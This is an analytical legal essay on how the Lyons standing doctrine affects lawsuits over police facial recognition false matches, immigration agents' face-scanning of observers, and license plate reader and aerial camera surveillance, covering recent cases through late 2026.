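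The argument is sound, but it would require a very large increase in risk. In the invented example, a person at a hundred times the average risk would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful arrest each year. To reach 1 in 10, his risk would have to be ten thousand times the average. The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for "real and immediate," but a judge applying *Lyons* would probably find 1 in 1,000 too low.

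To prove a much higher risk, a plaintiff would first have to show that their photo is still in the database. Search logs could show how often the software has returned it since the arrest. An expert could also run a large sample of images from old cases through the software and compare how often it returns the plaintiff's photo and an ordinary photo. Arrest files would show how often detectives act on a match without independent evidence. Detroit should have some of this material, because it keeps a log of requests and its lead reports must state how many other images of the same person the database holds.

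The police hold nearly all of this evidence, so a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before he can see it. Even if he wins, the injunction might not help anyone else much, because *Trump v. CASA* limits an injunction to what the plaintiffs need. A judge could decide that removing his photo from the database is a complete remedy for his unusual risk.

### Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach

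A Florida case filed on June 10, 2026, may test these arguments. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee had then picked him out of a lineup.

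The ACLU, which also represents Dillon, says the police withheld important facts from the court that issued the warrant. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular," while Dillon had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of license plate reader records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, Dillon seeks damages and an injunction requiring policy changes. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), last updated the day after the filing, reports no motion or ruling on standing. The defendants have an obvious *Lyons* argument.

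Having several defendants makes Dillon's task harder, because he needs standing against each of them. The Jacksonville Beach police made the case against him, but they have little reason to investigate a man who lives five hours away unless the software matches him again. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the system, which police use across the state, so it has more control over whether another false match occurs. However, a different agency might make the next arrest, and Pinellas could then blame another agency for the careless investigation.

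In announcing the suit, the ACLU cited two other wrongful arrests. One involved the Pinellas system, and in the other the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail. These cases are evidence that Dillon's arrest was not an isolated mistake and could help him prove a policy or custom, but they don't show that he is likely to be wrongly arrested again.

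### Damages suits in Kentucky and Nevada

Dillon can seek damages without showing that another false match is likely, as a recent Kentucky case illustrates. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a false match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Florence police detective Ryan Kilmer. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on November 6 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

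Osorio did not have to show that anyone would arrest him again. According to his complaint, the department's policy allowed detectives to use a match only as a lead, which supports his claim that Kilmer acted improperly. But if he sought an injunction governing future arrests, the city could cite the same policy as evidence that another such arrest would require an officer to break the rules.

The ruling may still influence other police departments. If more courts adopt it, detectives will find it harder to claim that the law was unclear, and cities will have a financial reason to train them. But each city can decide whether changing its practices is cheaper than paying for the occasional mistake.

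In September 2026 the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined a similar case in Reno, Nevada. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026) reports that police arrested the plaintiff, Jason Killinger, after a match by the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system. When a private business makes the match, an injunction against the police would be even harder to get, because the plaintiff would also have to predict which businesses will scan and report him.

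### Mobile Fortify and the Maine observers

In May 2025, federal immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photo of a face with about 200 million government images. The government keeps photos taken with the app for 15 years, along with the location of the encounter. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), which includes a ruling on standing under *Lyons*.

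The plaintiffs, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, were recording immigration arrests in South Portland in January 2026 when agents pointed phones at their faces. One agent told Fagan, "we have a nice little database," and said she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Another told Hilton that if she kept coming to "things like this," she would go on a watchlist and agents would come to her house that night. The women sued in February, claiming the government was retaliating against them for exercising their First Amendment right to observe and record officers in public.

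On March 23 Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order. The plaintiffs conceded that they did not know whether the agents had used Mobile Fortify. The government said that it had not put either woman in a database, that the agents had violated department policy, and that supervisors had told them not to make such threats again. On that evidence, Woodcock found no real and immediate threat that the conduct would happen again. He relied on *Lyons* and cited Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Vasquez Perdomo*.

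Woodcock contrasted the case with *Los Angeles Press Club v. Noem*, in which nearly 50 journalists, observers and protesters had described federal agents' use of force, and the court had found a widespread practice. He had sworn accounts from two women. He thought training and discipline might correct a few disobedient agents, but an agency-wide policy would call for more judicial intervention. He did not know whether he was dealing with a few such agents or a policy, and he stressed that further evidence might support the plaintiffs.

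He also worried about how an order protecting only two people would work, since nobody had explained how agents would recognize them. This is a serious practical problem because agents might have to identify every observer to learn which two they were forbidden to identify. A workable order would probably have to cover all observers.

The plaintiffs then obtained documents and testimony from the government, and in October they asked for a preliminary injunction. Their lawyers' motion, Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), says one team of agents reported that it was leading observers to their own homes, and the operation's command center replied, "Take em home." The department's designated witness testified that agents were allowed to do this. The motion also says an agent created an investigative record on another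 plaintiff, Carlyn Williams, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of it. It says that in June 2026 an agent led Hilton to the address on her driver's license.

If the court accepts this account, the plaintiffs will have a much stronger case for standing. They will have evidence of official approval, which Woodcock found missing in March, and of a second incident involving the same woman. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

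### Can observers show repetition more easily?

People who regularly observe immigration agents have an advantage over Williams and Dillon. They can say where and when they expect to meet agents again, and what they plan to do there is lawful, as it was for the Chicago plaintiffs who lived and worked where gunshot alerts were frequent. They also don't have to predict a software error, because they object to agents identifying and recording them at all, so a correct match injures them too.

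But going back to the scene proves only that the plaintiffs will meet agents, and they must still show that the agents are likely to retaliate. A federal case from Alabama, *Garcia Venegas v. Homan*, shows what evidence may be enough. Immigration agents detained a construction worker, a US citizen, at two building sites within about three weeks, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama (2026) found in May that he had standing. The case was not about face scanning, but the government made the same two arguments as in Maine, that no policy existed and that *Lyons* barred the request. At that early stage, the Alabama judge accepted the worker's allegations of a policy, along with statements from other workers, and gave little weight to an official who was merely "not aware of" one. Woodcock had demanded more evidence before issuing an emergency order, and each plaintiff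 in his case had described only one threatening encounter.

Observers may also have more trouble showing that they will meet agents again, because a frightened observer can stay home, whereas a construction worker has to return to building sites to earn a living. Hilton and Fagan's lawyer told Woodcock that they had passed up chances to observe agents, but had put no evidence of this in the record. Such evidence would support a claim that the threats had deterred them from exercising their rights, but it would also suggest that they were less likely to meet agents again. The best plaintiff may be someone who still goes out to observe but can document specific occasions when she stayed away.

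Two other cases avoid some of this difficulty. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that an Oregon judge issued a preliminary injunction in a suit over warrantless immigration arrests. Agents had used facial recognition among other tools, but the plaintiffs were challenging the arrests, so they did not need to show that another scan was likely.

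The other case, filed in California in July 2026, is about what the government does with the information it collects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, sued with three observers from Minnesota, South Carolina and California. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that agents collected their faces, license plates or other identifying details, and that the government kept the records and used them to retaliate, including by canceling membership in programs that speed travelers through airport security. The observers say the stored records and lost travel privileges are injuring them now. If they can prove that, *Lyons* should not prevent them from asking a court to order the records deleted or the privileges restored. They would still need to show a threat of future collection to get an order against more scanning.

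## License plate readers and aerial cameras: surveillance that is still going on

Like the observers in EPIC's case, drivers who challenge license plate readers say they are being injured now. These camera systems photograph passing vehicles, use software to read their plates, and store the time and place. Drivers will be photographed again the next time they pass a camera, so they do not have to predict a second false match. Two federal judges have accepted this as a basis for standing, but the drivers lost both cases.

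### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024. Their lawyers came from the Institute for Justice, which also represented the Pasco County residents. Their requests included an injunction, a declaration of their rights and attorneys' fees, but not damages, according to *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (Wagh, 2025). Unlike Lyons, who could still sue for money, Schmidt and Arrington would have had no case without standing to seek prospective relief.

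On January 27, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued an *Opinion and Order* (2026) setting out the facts, on which the two sides largely agreed. Norfolk has 176 Flock Safety cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. They run day and night and photograph nearly every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and records the vehicle's make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The city keeps the records for 21 days, down from 30 before a Virginia law took effect in July 2025, but officers can download data and keep it longer.

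Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's vehicle about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Outside the lawsuit, the police had never searched the stored data for either plaintiff's plates, and the plaintiffs agreed that they did not expect such a search.

### Standing against the cameras but not against queries

The city argued that nobody suffers an injury until an officer runs a query. Davis instead analyzed the system in two stages, as Judge Martha Pacold had done in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (2025), a challenge by two Cook County residents to the state's expressway cameras. Pacold found that the residents had standing to challenge the cameras, which would keep photographing their plates, but not the police's use of the database, because they had not shown a substantial risk that officers would soon look them up.

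Davis reached the same result in Norfolk. He quoted the *Lyons* requirement of a real threat of future injury and found that the plaintiffs easily met it for collection and storage, since the cameras were recording them every time they drove past. The city argued that a photograph taken on a public street cannot invade anyone's privacy. Davis treated that as an argument about whether the plaintiffs should win, which a judge has to leave aside when deciding standing.

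The reasons Lyons failed mostly don't apply at this stage. White thought Lyons would be choked again only if he resisted or an officer broke the rules, but a Norfolk driver is photographed without doing anything unusual, by cameras working as the city intends. Marshall's problem of the unknown next victim also disappears, because the cameras record practically everyone who drives past. That makes the injury very common, but each driver can still point to photographs of his own car.

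The *Lyons* problem returns when a driver challenges police searches of the recorded data, because an officer has to choose a particular car to look up, and a law-abiding driver usually cannot show that it will be his. Schmidt and Arrington barely contested this, because they were objecting to the recording itself.

A future plaintiff might contest this point more, because officers can also pull up every photograph one camera took during a chosen period, or search by a vehicle's appearance. Both kinds of search can return the cars of people nobody suspects. The agreed facts in Norfolk covered only searches for the plaintiffs' plate numbers, and Davis did not discuss whether these other searches had ever returned their cars. Someone the cameras photograph several times a day might well appear in the results. The system's usage records could show how often that happens, if a court ordered the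 city to produce them.

Under the two-stage approach, the drivers could challenge only the recording and storage, and an order against those might shut the system down. They had no standing to ask for a narrower order requiring a warrant for each query, which would leave the cameras running. A judge willing to require warrants may be reluctant to issue the broader order.

### Clapper and Wikimedia: knowing that the surveillance includes you

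In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke with people they thought the government would target. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending." They would be injured only if the government targeted their contacts, chose this law over its other powers, got a special court's approval and intercepted a conversation that included them. The Court also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

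The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, distinguished *Clapper* in *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2017). Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, alleged that its communications crossed every major internet link into and out of the United States, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was copying all the traffic on at least one of them. If so, the agency had to be copying some of Wikimedia's messages, no matter whom it was targeting. The court found that this was an actual injury with "nothing speculative" about it.

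Davis relied on *Wikimedia*. Norfolk argued that the case concerned the seizure of private emails, while its own cameras only photographed public streets. Davis rejected the distinction, pointing out that the Fourth Circuit had based standing on the interception and copying alone, even though Wikimedia had also alleged that the government reviewed some of the messages.

Norfolk's drivers had another advantage over Wikimedia, which was challenging a secret program. The government eventually defeated Wikimedia's lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. In Norfolk, the city agreed that its cameras try to photograph every passing car, and experts for both sides could analyze the photographs of the plaintiffs' vehicles. Residents of a city that operates its cameras openly will rarely have trouble proving that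 the police are recording them.

### Why the Norfolk drivers lost

To win, Schmidt and Arrington also had to prove that the system's surveillance of them was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Police conduct counts as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a person driving on public roads has no such expectation in his movements from one place to another. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone company, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements."

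The city used the ruling on standing against the plaintiffs. In *Carpenter*, the search took place when the police obtained the records, which is comparable to a query. The city argued that if Schmidt and Arrington could challenge only the taking and storing of photographs, then no one had tracked them and there was no search. Davis wrote that the city would surely win if this argument were correct, but he did not decide whether it was. The most serious problem for such lawsuits may be that drivers can easily establish standing to challenge collection, but the precedents that help them most are about the police looking at what someone has already collected.

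Davis considered what a query could reveal and still ruled for the city. The system recorded a full match of each plaintiff's plate two or three times a day on average, while the phone records in *Carpenter* gave about 101 locations a day. On days with more than one match, the photographs were typically taken miles apart, with 45 to 50 minutes between them. The cameras cover only 75 places on Norfolk's roughly 1,700 miles of road. The plaintiffs' cars were also among the 5 percent that the cameras matched most often, so the records would reveal less about most other drivers.

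The plaintiffs' experts showed that the data could help reconstruct a route, and the plaintiffs argued that officers could fill the gaps with other evidence. Davis answered that reconstructing one trip, or linking a car to one church, falls well short of recording all of a person's movements. If detectives need a stakeout or doorbell video to learn the rest, he reasoned, those methods, not the cameras, reveal the person's private life.

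This comparison with *Carpenter* is reasonable for Norfolk as it was in early 2025, but it gives other cities little certainty. Davis wrote that the answer was "not today," and acknowledged that cameras on one street corner after another might change it. A year earlier he had refused to dismiss the complaint because its untested allegations of dragnet surveillance were plausible. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Stanford law professor Orin Kerr criticizes rules that depend on the number of cameras because they encourage police to stay just under the limit. He thinks courts can coherently hold only that using such cameras on public roads is always a search or that it never is.

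### Baltimore's aerial images

Drivers in Norfolk could cite a case that plaintiffs had won in the same federal circuit. Baltimore police had hired a contractor to fly planes over the city, photographing about 90 percent of it for an estimated twelve hours a day. People and cars appeared as dots in the images. The contractor stored them for 45 days, or indefinitely if they were needed for legal proceedings. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local advocacy group, and other plaintiffs sued, with the ACLU representing them.

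The flights ended before the full Fourth Circuit ruled in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A narrow majority held that the dispute was still alive because the police had kept some of the images and the plaintiffs also wanted an order against using them. Without those images, the end of the program might have left nothing for a court to forbid, as in Pasco County. The majority also held that the plaintiffs had standing and would probably win. The stored images let police follow anyone's movements outdoors during the day, so the court held that looking at them was a search and required a warrant.

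This argument would be less useful against a city that deletes its records quickly. If Norfolk turned off its cameras, nearly all of its stored photographs would be gone within three weeks, and a lawsuit could continue only over data officers had downloaded.

Davis distinguished the Baltimore case because the planes had recorded every outdoor movement while they were flying, whereas Norfolk's cameras record a car only as it passes. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on standing. By Davis's account, the Baltimore majority was concerned with access to stored data, which Schmidt and Arrington could not challenge. The difference may be that an aerial image shows everyone outdoors in the area, so an officer who follows one dot also sees the others, while a license plate query returns one car. If that distinction is right, it would help a driver whose car appears when officers pull every photograph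 from a camera.

### The appeals and the Supreme Court's location data ruling

The plaintiffs in both plate reader cases appealed. After Pacold's ruling, the Illinois plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. She entered final judgment in May 2025, dismissing the database claims for lack of jurisdiction and the camera claims on the merits, according to the *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* docket that accompanies Moore (2024). The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal on September 29, 2026, and the judges seemed skeptical of reviving the case, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*. The Schmidt appeal is before the Fourth Circuit. No decision in either appeal had been reported by early December.

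Both courts will have to consider *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, after the two trial judges ruled. Police had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. The Court held that obtaining Google's location records this way was a search. *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of license plate* (Bilyk, 2026) describes the central question in the Illinois appeal as whether a recent Supreme Court decision on phone location data should change how courts treat plate readers.

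*Chatrie* probably helps the drivers on one point. The police in that case obtained no more than about two hours of any phone's movements, so it is now harder to argue that the Fourth Amendment protects only a record of nearly everything a person does. But people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, where a camera at an intersection can't record them. In both *Chatrie* and *Carpenter*, a private company had collected the data for its own purposes before the police asked for it. Neither case decided whether the government conducts a search merely by recording people itself, the only question Davis and Pacold found the drivers had standing to raise.

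An appeals court could therefore strengthen protection against queries and still reject these two lawsuits. The drivers would benefit only if the court held that creating a searchable record is a search, or that they have standing to challenge queries of it.

### Suing in state court

Article III does not apply to state courts, so plaintiffs there may be able to challenge police searches of plate data without predicting which car the police will look up next. California, for example, lets taxpayers sue to stop illegal spending by local governments. Two nonprofits that serve San Jose residents, SIREN and CAIR California, sued the city in a California court, represented by the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025) reports that the city's network has nearly 500 readers and collects millions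 of records a month.

The lawsuit was over warrantless searches of the stored data, which Schmidt and Arrington had no standing to challenge in federal court. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the lawsuit on the merits on October 2, 2026. He rejected claims under the California Constitution's privacy guarantee and its ban on unreasonable searches (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). He followed a California appeals court, which had found that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets.

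Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argue that the judge ignored the Supreme Court's concern about combining data on a person over time. They promised an appeal, and *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (Cedar News, 2026) reported in November that the groups were pursuing one. San Jose also faces a separate federal lawsuit over its license plate readers.

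If the groups win on appeal, a state court could order San Jose to get a warrant before searching its records, which would protect every driver in the city. A ruling by California's highest court would bind courts throughout the state, and the US Supreme Court could not overturn it if it rested only on California law. But it would not bind other states, and it could not directly control how federal agencies use plate data they already have.

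State laws can also have their own injury requirements. A California appeals court recently ruled against Guillermo Mata, a driver who had sued Digital Recognition Network, a private company, under the state's plate reader statute. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, says the court wrongly added an "actual harm" requirement, and that mass collection is the harm the statute was meant to prevent. If the requirement stands, people suing under the statute may have to show more than that a camera recorded them. The requirement would not necessarily apply to constitutional claims like those in San Jose.

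### Asking a judge to exclude evidence

A criminal defendant can challenge a query without satisfying *Lyons*, because he is asking the judge to exclude evidence from a past search.

In *United States v. Kyle*, an Oklahoma deputy saw a car with California plates and queried two databases, which returned more than 50 sightings of it across several states over about a month. On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence because the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop and because the warrantless query was itself a search (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026, *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*). Hill acknowledged that nearly every other court had ruled the opposite way on queries. But *Knotts* had involved a simple radio beeper in one car, and the Supreme Court had left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be different.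 Hill thought *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* supported treating it differently.

In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). The man had relied on Hill's ruling, but Lewis found its reasoning unpersuasive and repeated the principle from *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

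Neither ruling binds the other judge. The facts in the Oklahoma case were unusually favorable to the defendant, because the data covered several states and the deputy had no apparent reason for the query except an out-of-state plate. The Oklahoma ruling may not remain a precedent on plate readers, because an appeals court could uphold it on the prolonged stop alone.

Other criminal appeals may settle more. In the Fifth Circuit, a man convicted over armed robberies in North Texas is challenging the use of Flock cameras to track him (Jones and Freemon, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). In the Sixth Circuit, EFF and the ACLU have filed a brief supporting the defendant in *United States v. Sturdivant* (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). If either court holds that a query requires a warrant,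 police throughout that circuit will have a strong reason to get one, because courts could otherwise exclude their evidence. Officers there would also find it harder to claim qualified immunity in a later damages suit.

However, excluding evidence does not require the police to delete records or remove cameras. A defendant who shows that a search was unlawful can still be convicted, either on other evidence or because courts often admit what the search found if officers reasonably believed it was lawful under binding precedent.

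When police look up someone they never charge, there is also no evidence to exclude. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) mentions numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women. A woman who discovered that an officer had looked her up this way could sue for damages, but to get an injunction in federal court she would have to show that an officer was likely to do it again.
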